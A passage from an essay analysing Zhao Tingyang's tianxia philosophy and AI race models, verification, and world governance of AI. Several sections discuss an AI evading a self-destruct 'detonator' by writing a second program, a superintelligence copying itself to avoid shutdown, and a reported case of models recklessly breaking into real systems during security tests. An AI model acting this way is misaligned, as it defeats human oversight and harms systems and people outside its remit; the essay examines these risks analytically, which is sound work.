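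This does not answer Pfannkuche. Cooperation already produces a surplus in the prisoner's dilemma, where 4 + 4 is more than 5 + 1, and a constrained maximizer wants his share of it. The villagers also lived together for years and could see who failed to turn up at harvest, and selfish people cooperate under those conditions too. Gauthier's theory and Zhao's both have difficulty when people cannot tell a constrained maximizer from a cheat who imitates one. Even if a government announces that it has given up exclusive gain, its rival will still want to check how many AI chips it has.

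Müller asked what would sustain cooperation when each party needs assurance about the others. She suggested a central power that punishes defectors, altruism, or spontaneous convergence. Zhao answered that stable rules come from either mature custom or strong authority, and that altruists are too rare to sustain a social order. He did not trust political authority, markets or elections to sustain one either, and said he hoped for an institution that would achieve Confucian improvement. Until such an institution exists, rival states have to rely on what they can verify themselves.

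### How published models describe the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early and influential model of an AI race, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each competitor has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the competitor with the highest c − s wins, but a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

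Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.8. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, the leader wins by 0.4 to 0.3. The rival can overtake it by cutting safety to 0.35, and the leader then has to cut its own. If the rival is willing to cut safety almost to zero, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level below about 0.1, the size of its lead. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that competitors who know too much about each other's progress may take greater risks. That complicates the case for inspection, since inspectors who confirm that a rival is obeying the rules may also learn how close behind it is.

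Other models differ in whom an accident harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones, but only the unsafe developers bear the risk of an accident. This assumption fits a company ruined by its own faulty product, but not a loss of control over superintelligence, which would harm careful and careless states alike.

The current dispute is largely about whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the first view. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ is positive and represents the intensity of the rivalry. Because safety work slows capability growth, each state does as little of it as possible. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so this conclusion is close to an assumption.

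Katzke and Futerman (2025) take the second view in *The Manhattan Trap*. They describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", with the same structure as the assurance game above. They argue that states could cooperate even with far from perfect verification, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race that might kill everyone. This agrees with the illustration, in which the necessary trust falls as L grows. But the necessary trust rises if states also dread being left behind. With an L of 10, the threshold is 1/10 when the lone restrainer loses 1 point compared with racing, and 4/13, or about 31 percent, when it loses 4.

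Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to accommodate both views in one model. Two states each choose to pause, which is safe, or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on four quantities: the gap in capability between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the system, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Different values produce four "worlds":

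- In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the feared catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear the rival's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can be stable, and the result depends on what each expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, seeing a small chance to overtake it.

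Zhao's principles bear most directly on the winner's advantage, which in this model includes hostility between the states and how much the loser shares in the benefits. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as this advantage shrinks. Relational rationality would reduce the hostility, and Confucian improvement would spread the benefits. But a higher estimate of the danger can also move states from Preemption to Trust without changing their values. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is still limited, though growing as more people take the danger seriously.

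*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that, if the winner gains enough, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The illustration suggests how both results can be right. When a state thinks its rival will race anyway and its own restraint would not make the world noticeably safer, it faces about the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it races, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. When its restraint would reduce the danger, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether two careless projects are much more dangerous than one, which is an engineering question.

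### The cost of checking

If trust has to reach some threshold, states need ways to raise it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a serious scare can push even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly, but adds that they might do so only if each can verify the other's compliance. Verification is difficult when a state is determined to evade it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments may spend billions of dollars on evading inspection. In the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China lead a coalition, and each independently tries to verify compliance.

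Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning the race, and warns that verification alone might leave an agreement unstable.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how this time shrinks. In his scenario, a follower six months behind the leader gets 81 percent of its initial progress from "diffusion", meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader's work. This is literally the imitation Zhao describes. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and has to rely on its own research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

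Both states then agree to pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which increases how fast a cheat could move. By month 24 of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12. Gan calculates that the agreement can hold only while the response time is at least 6.89 months, because with less time the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the states gain from cooperating. The agreement reaches that point after 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both states carry out verified safety research during the pause, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no voluntary agreement is possible.

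Gan describes these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. They are useful to compare with the five-year pause between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his model, neither improvement alone comes close to five years. An agreement that starts with enough trust can therefore fail later just because more chips are available, even if the parties' motives have not worsened. Zhao's account of relational rationality does not cover this, since it concerns what the parties want and not how quickly they could act on a change of mind.

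### Who can say no

Confucian improvement gives every party a veto. Suppose that a safety agreement would bring three states gains of 10, 10 and 0. This is a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one, so the third state can block the agreement even though it would lose nothing by it. If the first two states each transfer 1 to the third, the gains become 9, 9 and 2, and the agreement passes. Similarly, if the owners of a dangerous laboratory would lose by closing it, the people whom the closure protects could buy them out.

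Where the parties can pay each other, Confucian improvement is much less restrictive than it looks, because a tiny payment turns a Pareto improvement into a Confucian one. But the test does not determine the size of the payment. The first two states might offer the third 0.01, or the third might hold out for 6, and either result would pass the test. Buying out dangerous laboratories also gives people a reason to open more of them.

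Some goods are also impossible to share out. In the formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a ψ of exactly 1 means that one state's gain is always the other's loss, so no change in their capabilities can improve the position of both. More intense rivalry makes an improvement possible again. If ψ is 1.5 and both states give up 2 units of capability, each loses 2 and gains 3 from its rival's loss. Bitter rivals may thus have reason to disarm together, if each can be sure the other is doing it. In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock says that Washington and Beijing both see their competition as zero-sum, which corresponds to a ψ of 1, and he thinks they are both wrong.

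Müller's second question, about fairness, was how Zhao defines an advantage and from what baseline he measures it. In the worked game, 4,4 is an improvement on 2,2, but so is 5.9 for one state and 2.1 for the other. The baseline matters even more when the parties are unequal. Suppose one state is so far ahead that a mutual race would give it 4.5 and its rival 1. Mutual restraint at 4,4 would then leave the leader worse off and fail the Confucian test, while a change to 4.6 and 1.1 would pass. Zhao answers Müller by deriving mutual safety from coexistence, but this does not supply a baseline.

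Pfannkuche argued that Pareto improvements cannot be the standard of justice, because even a slave society allows them. Zhao's stricter test faces the same objection, since a master who gives his slaves better food and gets more work out of them makes everyone better off, yet they remain slaves. Zhao conceded that gains for everyone might not make a society fully just. He still thought his test better than the alternatives, including Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. He is right on that narrower point. A change that brought two parties gains of 10 each and a third party a loss of 5 would satisfy Kaldor–Hicks even if nobody compensated the third party.

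The dominant party Gosepath described, which has no reason to share, could also pass the test by offering everyone small gains. Gosepath added that a clever ruler can use ideology to persuade people that their subordination is just. Zhao replied that Confucian improvement does not promise equal welfare, which he considers an unrealistic and even harmful aim. Zhao also relied on shared human weakness, which superintelligence might end, at least for whoever controlled it.

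Yao Xuanmin (2012), in *誰之「合作」？何種「可欲」？* ("Whose Cooperation? Desirable in What Sense?"), made a related criticism of an earlier book by Zhao. Yao argued that people in a dominant position are often the ones who call for cooperation, because it suits them, and that they also decide what counts as cooperating. A pause in AI development is open to this suspicion. In Gan's model, a pause is a Confucian improvement from which both countries gain, but it also preserves their existing shares of strategic control, and therefore their ranking.

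Equality also creates difficulties. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are level in the race. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A dominant state may be able to act cautiously because it expects to win anyway, but Gosepath worries that it would have no reason to share what it won.

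### Choosing the numbers

A model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and which of those assumptions matter most. The models above refute the claim that self-interest always compels states to race, because for some payoffs it does not. They cannot establish which payoffs real governments face. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn readers to consider only the order of the numbers in their tables, not their size. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, but thresholds such as 1/2 and 4/5 also depend on size, so they are not estimates of how much trust the United States or China needs.

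The players may not know their own payoffs. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, none of the governments and companies competing for supremacy has a clear vision of what winning would look like. Hershock also objects to one-shot prisoner's dilemmas because the stakes keep changing while the parties compete. A two-player payoff table also treats a state as a single player, although the companies that build the systems have their own interests.

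Evidence about how each side sees the danger would help, but it is limited. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries and found experts in each who feared runaway self-improvement and systems that escape human control. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection does not show how common such fears are or whether they influence policy. Dong doubts that governments will agree on a definition of the risk, because each promotes the one that suits its own strengths.

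Such a disagreement could lead both governments to race. Suppose, in the worked game, that one government puts the expected loss from a race at 3 and the other at 0.5. The first would restrain itself if it trusted the second to do the same. But the second expects to gain by racing whatever the first does, so the first will race too if it knows this.

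## What Zhao argues about AI risk

Zhao argues that a machine threatens humanity only once it becomes self-aware, and that until then people can control it, however capable it is. He developed this view between 2018 and 2022 in an essay, an article, a book chapter and a short book. Where the danger lies matters because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is may end up racing each other.

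### Near and distant worries

Zhao's 2018 essay, which Ding introduced to English-speaking readers, separates the danger of superintelligence from four near-term worries: self-driving cars, unemployment, alienation between people, and AI weapons. On self-driving cars, Zhao considers a different paradox from the one philosophers usually discuss, the trolley problem, in which somebody must choose whom a runaway vehicle will kill. On unemployment, he argues that Marx failed to predict high technology.

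In his chapter for the Berggruen Institute's volume, published in English in 2021, Zhao writes more about work and alienation. He expects new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did after earlier technological revolutions, but he doubts that anything can replace the experience of working. He thinks that if machines supplied every good and service, people would stop needing one another, and so would lose interest in one another and find little meaning in their lives.

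Zhao is even more pessimistic about inequality. He argues that abundance cannot end the competition for power and status, because they are worth having only when most people lack them. A small class that monopolized longer life or greater intelligence might keep everyone else down permanently, or the rest might rebel and ruin both sides. Zhao thinks that wars over such privileges, with no self-aware machine involved, could destroy humanity before any super AI could.

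### Two kinds of upgrade

The chapter distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing already does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection in what they do without becoming a higher kind of being. Similarly, a program that gets better at Go has had only a technological upgrade, while a machine that could reflect on itself and choose its own ends would have had an existential one.

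Zhao calls such a machine a "super-Turing machine". An ordinary Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of a computer, follows a fixed table of rules. According to Xuejian Zhou, the "myth" in the title of the 2022 book is the arrival of this new being, which would disrupt humanity's standing as a subject, and the "elegy" is the resulting crisis in human destiny.

Zhao doubts that technological upgrades alone can produce an existential upgrade. He cites the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved". In Zhao's view, arithmetic would never have produced such a statement unaided, and Gödel had to force the system to reflect on itself. He thinks a computer likewise will never reflect on its own rules unless scientists give it the ability. He adds that machines cannot cope with paradoxes or infinity. A computer asked for the last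 digit of pi will calculate forever, while a person knows to leave the question alone.

The analogy is weak. Gödel's statement was always a statement of arithmetic, and he discovered a way to read it as referring to itself. Computers handle self-reference routinely, since a program can print, inspect and rewrite its own code. Infinity is no great obstacle either, because the proof that pi is irrational has finitely many steps and implies that pi has no last digit. A present-day chatbot will give that answer. None of this shows that a computer could become self-aware, but it removes Zhao's main reason for thinking that computation alone could never produce self-awareness.

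In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) gives language a large role. People can describe a natural language in that same language, as they do in dictionaries and grammar books. Zhao fears that a machine with its own all-purpose language, equal in capacity to a human one, could remake its own system with new rules. The third chapter of the 2022 book repeats the warning. In Zhou's summary, the machine could use its language to reinterpret and redefine every system of programs.

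The Berggruen chapter goes further and treats human-level conversation as a sign of awareness, which is how Zhao understands the Turing test. This is now a problem for him because chatbots discuss grammar fluently, including the grammar of their own sentences. Either they have crossed his threshold, or conversation is a poor sign of crossing it.

### Machines without desires

Zhao thinks that giving AI systems good values, as many AI safety researchers try to do, would make matters worse. In the 2019 article he writes that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostilities are based on them.

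The Berggruen chapter raises three objections to the idea. People's values conflict, so a machine that adopted one set would oppose people who hold another. Machines with their own emotions and values would probably make human quarrels worse. A self-aware machine would put its own interests first, so it would probably delete an ethical code that served only humans, much as people delete a computer virus.

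Zhao therefore hopes that any super AI will have no desires, and compares such a mind to the Buddha's. He recalls the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, whom the gods still feared after imprisoning him under a mountain. The Monkey King stopped being a threat only when he attained Buddhahood.

The first objection is serious, and researchers who work on AI values have no agreed answer to it. But the third is hard to reconcile with Zhao's hope for a mind without desires. A machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to delete its ethical code or care about its freedom. Zhao's self-aware machine is dangerous because it wants something. If the danger comes from wanting, a machine may not need self-awareness to be dangerous, since a chess program pursues checkmate without knowing that it exists.

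### The safety conditions

Ding found three safety conditions in the 2018 essay: boundless energy, a self-destruct device and a tianxia system. In the later chapter, Zhao keeps the first two but warns that the device might fail. He also adds a ban on all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection and treats tianxia as the political means of enforcing limits.

Zhao wants nearly unlimited solar or fusion power so that humans and machines need not fight over energy. But abundance does not end every conflict, according to his own account of power and status. A machine that wanted to be safe from human interference would have a reason to compete for control even if electricity were free.

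Zhao calls the self-destruct device a "Gödelian Program Detonator". It would go off if the AI tried to alter or delete its own program or remove the detonator. Gödel showed that every system of a certain kind contains a statement it cannot prove, and the name reflects a hope that engineers could similarly build a weak point into an AI that it could not resolve. But an unprovable statement is very different from code that a machine cannot delete.

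The trigger is also hard to specify. AI systems learn by changing their own parameters, so a device that reacted to every change would prevent learning, and one that allowed harmless changes would have to recognize which ones were harmless. The AI might also leave its own program unchanged and write a second one without a detonator.

Zhao acknowledges some of these problems. He describes the detonator as a philosophical fancy that would depend on science to become real, and concedes that a self-reflective AI might find a way around it. He also imagines a super AI with something like a mental disorder, which sets out to destroy itself once people depend on it for survival. He concludes that the only sure protection is never to build such a machine.

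Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reports that the proposer of a "Gödel bomb", which is evidently Zhao's detonator, has abandoned the idea. Yang would prefer a superintelligence that treats humans as ends and would shut down if people ordered it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself elsewhere. But Yang's principle is also an ethical code that humans have put into a machine, so Zhao's worry that the machine could delete such a code still applies.

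A ban needs somebody to enforce it, and Zhao looks to tianxia to fill that role. He thinks that once capital, technology and political power have combined, ethical criticism cannot stop them, so the limits have to come from a political authority.

Zhao takes the standard for those limits from the ancient *Book of Changes* and its idea of *shengsheng*, the continuing and flourishing of life. On his reading, people invent things to secure their future, so no one may develop an invention that could end it. He calls developing one a gamble. He also objects to even a kindly super AI that protected people, because he thinks they would be living under a ruler of their own making.

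### Other Chinese philosophers

Several of Zhao's colleagues in the Berggruen project are calmer. Song, who edited the volume, reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many of the philosophers who contributed share Zhao's concern that people could lose their autonomy and sense of purpose. Confucians seem the most alarmed, largely because robots that look after the elderly would intrude on family duties. But many of the philosophers do not believe that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence.

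Others are less troubled by the prospect. Song observes that Daoist teaching is full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars are considering whether people might accept AI systems as companions or friends. She thinks one reason is that none of China's three main traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. This is an editor's impression of her field, not a survey, but it shows that Chinese thinkers do not all share Zhao's alarm about AI.

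Song and Zhao both draw on the *Book of Changes*. Song reads it as showing that change and uncertainty are normal, which makes new technology less frightening, while Zhao finds in it a limit that no technology may cross. According to Song, many Chinese philosophers want humans to examine and improve themselves first, because people who are not ethically responsible will not create morally sound AI. Zhao, however, has little faith in ethics without political power behind it.

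Wang and Ma, who are outside the project, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that AI could have features of consciousness. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. They also use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in a harmonious society.

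Yang disagrees with Zhao about the size of the change. In a 2025 article in *Social Sciences in China*, Yang argues that "existential upgrade" suits ordinary AI but is too gradual a term for superintelligence, and proposes "existential leap" instead. "Existential leap" comes from Kierkegaard's account of Abraham, who trusted God enough to offer up his son. Yang suggests that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally but may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally.

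### The threshold in 2026

Zhao held that machines without self-awareness cannot think beyond their programming or invent new rules, and that people can always control them. Both claims can now be compared with later events.

Recent evidence counts against the first claim, that a machine is confined to what its programmers had thought of. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

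In his Berggruen chapter, Zhao predicts that AI will one day answer questions such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He calls this computation rather than thought, because humans have already thought about such questions. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which people had thought about for more than 160 years without finding a proof. Zhao could still say, correctly, that AI systems work within the accepted rules of mathematics and do not write new ones, but the same is true of nearly every human mathematician.

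The evidence on control is more mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

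Some of this fits Zhao's account. A human mistake made the break-ins possible, the models were not hiding from their makers, and the incidents fell far short of the mortal threat he expects from a self-aware machine. But the incidents also show that people can lose control of a system for a while because it pursues an assigned task too single-mindedly. That explanation holds whether or not the models had any self-awareness.

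Zhao might answer that these systems are already self-aware. If so, his threshold is useless as a warning, because the world has passed it without noticing. There is no accepted test for self-awareness in a machine, so inspectors could not enforce a ban on self-aware machines. A government could build whatever it liked and declare it not self-aware.

### Whether the case for a world authority survives

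Zhao argues that some technology could destroy or subjugate humanity, and that a world authority has to restrain competing states and companies because they will not restrain themselves. Self-awareness matters only to the claim that technology could be this dangerous, and other dangers could support that claim instead. One is a highly capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal without being self-aware. Another is Zhao's own scenario, in which a small class uses technology to dominate everyone else.

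The case therefore still holds, and is in one respect more urgent, because the danger starts earlier than he thought. But the authority would have a much larger job. If only self-aware machines were dangerous, it could ban a kind of machine that nobody yet depends on and leave the rest of the industry alone, which states might accept fairly easily. Without the self-awareness threshold, it would have to judge ordinary commercial and military systems by what they can do, and decide how much risk is too much.

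Confucian improvement would also be harder to satisfy, because withdrawing a useful product hurts its owners and users immediately. More people would need compensation than after a ban on a machine that does not exist, which would mainly disappoint those who hoped to build it.

Giving up the threshold also leaves more to national governments. If a hospital's AI gives bad advice, the country's own regulators can deal with it. The argument for a world authority is strongest for harms that cross borders and that nobody can undo, and does not extend to AI in general.

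### AI as danger and precondition

In the 2019 Berlin debate that Zhao and colleagues published, Neuhäuser asked what material conditions tianxia would need. Zhao listed the internet, AI, quantum technology, controlled fusion and a global currency, perhaps a digital one. He said these would change the whole world, not just one country or region. He repeated the point about AI and energy in the 2024 interview, but did not explain on either occasion what AI would do for a world government. Presumably it would help run such a complicated system and produce enough wealth to make sharing easier.

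In the same answer to Neuhäuser, Zhao warned that technology could also bring a new despotism, which he believed was already approaching. He recalled that people had hoped the internet would create a free and democratic virtual society, but it had amplified prejudice and hatred instead. He concluded that the further technology advances, the more the world needs tianxia. In this argument, AI makes tianxia both necessary and possible, but it could also allow a despot to take control of the world before tianxia is established.

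The self-awareness threshold would remove much of this tension, because people could use safe, unaware AI to build tianxia, and tianxia could then prevent anyone from building self-aware AI. This plan fails if capable AI is dangerous before it is self-aware.

Zhao told Neuhäuser that a tianxia order must belong to everyone and that nobody may possess it. But the AI systems and power plants it depends on will have owners, who will be in a strong position when the world writes its constitution.

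By 2024 Zhao was also asking whether humans and AI could develop "trans-subjectivity", a standpoint that does not start from any single subject. In the interview he named cooperation between the two among the political issues of the future. An AI would presumably have to be some kind of subject to take part, which he wanted to forbid in his earlier chapter. It is also unclear how such a being would fit into an order with no outside. Zhao's tianxia treats nobody as an enemy by nature, but his safety conditions would put a bomb inside a self-aware machine before it had done anything wrong.

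## World institutions for AI and other dangerous technologies

Zhao has only outlined the world authority he wants. He has explained how it would share power with states and make decisions by vote, but has said much less about how it would enforce them.

### A level above the state

In the Berlin debate that he and colleagues published, Zhao proposed a level above the existing states, with a world constitution and its own institutions. States would keep the final say over their domestic affairs. The upper level would deal with global problems, which he listed as world peace, clashes of civilizations, nuclear weapons, climate change, energy, AI, gene technology, the internet, global finance, and human rights and duties.

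He told Celikates that this would not be a world state. It also would not be a union of "world citizens" with no local loyalties, since he thinks such citizens cannot exist until there is a political world for them to belong to. Keeping the states also partly addresses Kant's fear that a single world government would become a despotism.

Zhao does not think the United Nations can serve as the upper level, because its power is no higher than that of its member states. He is nearly right, although the UN Charter allows the Security Council to give orders that bind every member. Any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, so the Council can overrule most states, but not permanent members such as the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest AI.

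Not every Chinese scholar shares his low opinion of the UN. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Beijing think tank, writes in a journal of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that the UN is the most universal, representative and authoritative platform for governing AI. Li concedes that the UN's gradual, consensus-based mechanisms move much more slowly than the technology.

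The border between Zhao's two levels, the state and the world, is not clear. If a government uses AI to watch its own citizens, that looks like a domestic affair, which Zhao leaves to states, but it also involves AI and human rights, which he assigns to the world level. In a federation, a supreme court usually settles such disputes, and whoever settles them has a good deal of power over both levels.

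### Voting for and against

Zhao thinks a constitution should be a contract that everyone makes with the government and with everyone else. He told Müller that no existing constitution meets this standard, because unanimous consent is practically impossible. He concluded that the closest thing to it is a system that decides rationally, and smart democracy is his attempt at such a system.

As Zhao explained to Hanafi, each person has two votes, one for what they like and one against what they dislike. The option with the highest net approval (votes for minus votes against) wins. In Zhao's example, option A has 51 percent for and 31 percent against, a net approval of 20. Option B has 41 percent for and 11 percent against, a net of 30, so B wins even though a majority voted for A. If two options tie, the one with more votes in its favor wins.

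Zhao says that dislike matters even more than like, which suits a philosophy that puts reducing hostility before exclusive gain. The rule also helps the permanent minorities Pfannkuche worried about, because a minority that may never get its favorite option can still help defeat the one it fears. The drawback is that a bland proposal can beat a popular one. An option with 31 percent in favor and none against would also defeat A.

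Voters could also manipulate the count. If a fifth of A's supporters, about 10 percent of all voters, used their spare negative votes against B, even without disliking it, B's net approval would fall to 20 and A would win the tie.

### From oracles to committees

The popular vote is only the first stage. Experts then judge whether the public's choice is feasible, and may reject it. Zhao takes this idea from Jizi, a statesman who advised the Zhou some 3,000 years ago. Jizi's scheme had five votes. The ruler, the majority of the ministers and the majority of the people had one each, and two kinds of divination supplied the others, which expressed the will of heaven. Zhao gives the rules roughly as follows:

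- If all five votes favor a proposal, it is the best choice.
- If both divinations favor it but only one of the human votes does, it is reasonable under certain conditions.
- If one divination opposes it, unanimous human support is enough only for controllable matters at home, and not for ventures abroad.
- If both divinations oppose it, nobody may carry it out, however much people want it.

Zhao says nobody ever put the scheme into practice. He defends the oracles by arguing that people at the time considered divination credible knowledge, much as people now trust science. For a world without monarchs, he cuts the five votes to three, one each for the public, a committee of scientists, and a committee of humanities scholars. The committee members would be people of high standing whom no government or party controls. He does not seem to have settled on this arrangement, because he mentioned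 only a scientific committee to Hanafi and in the 2024 interview.

### A limit on training: an illustration

Suppose a world body used this system to decide whether to limit the training of advanced AI. The options and percentages here are invented, and Zhao has not discussed such a case.

| Option | For | Against | Net approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban training runs larger than any so far | 44 | 36 | 8 |
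| Allow larger runs only with a license from the world authority | 33 | 9 | 24 |
| Set no limit | 23 | 45 | −22 |

In an ordinary election the ban would win with 44 percent. Under Zhao's rule the license wins, because few people object to it.

The license then goes to the two committees and becomes law if both approve. But suppose the scientists approve because they think inspectors could find unlicensed runs, while the humanities scholars object that licenses would stop poorer countries from building their own advanced AI. Zhao has not said what happens when his committees disagree. Jizi would have let such a proposal go ahead only at home, and only if people could control the results. Nobody is outside a world body, so only the second condition matters. It would rule out permission to build a machine that nobody could switch off, but would probably allow a license that the authority can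 withdraw.

If both committees reject the license, training remains unlimited, which is the outcome the voters liked least. A veto protects people from rash decisions only when doing nothing is safe. If the ballot had asked whether to *allow* larger runs, the same two vetoes would have stopped them. Zhao could fix this by forbidding larger runs until both the public and the committees approve. That would fit his view that nobody may gamble with the future of humanity, but it would let two small committees halt an industry.

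The committees would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the scientific panel on AI that the UN set up in 2025 warned in its first report that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to act has passed. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added that science cannot at present guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The committees would therefore reject every large run if they required proof of safety, and might approve nearly all of them if they required proof of danger.

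Giving every person an equal vote would also shift power among states. About a third of the world's people live in India and China, and about 4 percent live in the United States. The US government would have to let foreigners decide what American companies may build.

### Who picks the experts

Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts, and pointed out that experts often divide along political lines. Zhao replied that nomination is always a problem and that he knows of no perfect solution. He would choose experts by reputation, which he calls an obvious social fact, and would look for people such as leading scientists who have won significant prizes. He expects them to have political leanings and hopes they will be honest. He said that reputation may mislead, but that knowledge is certainly better than ignorance.

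Eminent AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed such fears for years. All three have the reputation to qualify for Zhao's committee, so its verdict would depend on how many people of each opinion the nominators picked.

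What is feasible is also hard to separate from what is desirable. Scientists might estimate that a training run carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. Whether that is too much depends on what people are willing to risk and for what benefit, and winning a prize in computer science does not qualify anyone to decide that for them. A committee that rejected the run would be making a choice that Zhao reserves for the public.

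In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) instead proposes a citizens' assembly of ordinary people that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and the leading AI laboratories. Organizers usually fill such assemblies by lot, and the members hear experts before they decide. Choosing members by lot would address Zhao's complaint that money and media mislead voters, since nobody could know in advance whom to target. But the members could still misjudge a technical question, which Zhao's committees are meant to prevent.

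Zhao told Hanafi that super AI might one day help smart democracy by working alongside human minds. The body that regulates AI would then take advice from a kind of AI that Zhao said in his earlier work nobody should build.

### Language, court and capital

Debray's questions, in his exchange with Zhao, are more basic. He asked about the language and court of a world constitution, who would nominate the judges, and where the capital would be, and said that these practical questions remained unanswered. Zhao's essay comes before Debray's response, so it does not answer him directly, but Zhao's comparison with Switzerland suggests how he might. Bern, the capital, is essentially a coordination point, and the presidency rotates and has so little power that some citizens cannot name the president.

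Agreeing on official languages would be relatively easy. The Swiss constitution has equally valid texts in German, French and Italian, and the UN Charter originally had five. Rival powers have also agreed on sites for the UN's offices, so they could presumably agree on a capital.

The court would be much harder to establish. The International Court of Justice can generally hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A tianxia court would also have to rule on states that had not accepted its jurisdiction, deciding, for instance, whether a secret military data center is a domestic affair. The great powers would be unlikely to obey the court unless they chose its judges, in which case it could hardly make such rulings.

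Debray also wrote that "any federation must be created by a federator", a central power that imposes unity. Swiss history supports this claim. The Swiss adopted their federal constitution in 1848, a year after a short civil war in which the majority of the cantons defeated an alliance of Catholic ones. The constitution bound even the cantons that had voted against it. Debray was, however, partly attacking a view Zhao does not hold, that nation-states would disappear.

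The Swiss example supports Zhao's argument in another way. Switzerland's federal government decides whether anyone may build a nuclear power plant, and no canton can overrule it. A center can evidently control a dangerous technology strictly while leaving its members alone in most other matters.

### Companies

Zhao and colleagues record that Neuhäuser asked how anyone could establish tianxia if companies resisted it, or whether companies might help to bring it about. He also asked whether companies could exist under tianxia and, if not, who would organize large economic undertakings. Zhao admitted he had not studied companies. He described only a mixed civilization that inherits "genes" from capitalism, socialism and other systems, and said this was not a prediction.

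The upper level of a two-level order could give orders to states and leave them to control their own companies, or it could regulate the companies directly, as the European Commission does when it fines them for breaking competition law. Direct regulation seems better suited to AI, because a government that relies on a company for tax revenue and military technology has reasons to overlook its risks. But a state would give up more control by accepting foreign inspectors in its companies than by signing a treaty it enforces itself.

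Companies already take part in world politics without belonging to any world institution. Li Yan observes, in the same Fudan journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, that some of them hold power that once belonged only to nation-states. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei told the UN that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

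Companies may therefore resist a world authority less than Neuhäuser feared. But they risk little by asking for rules that nobody can yet impose. Obeying a rule that forbade them to train their next model would be better evidence that they accept such an authority.

### What the UN has built

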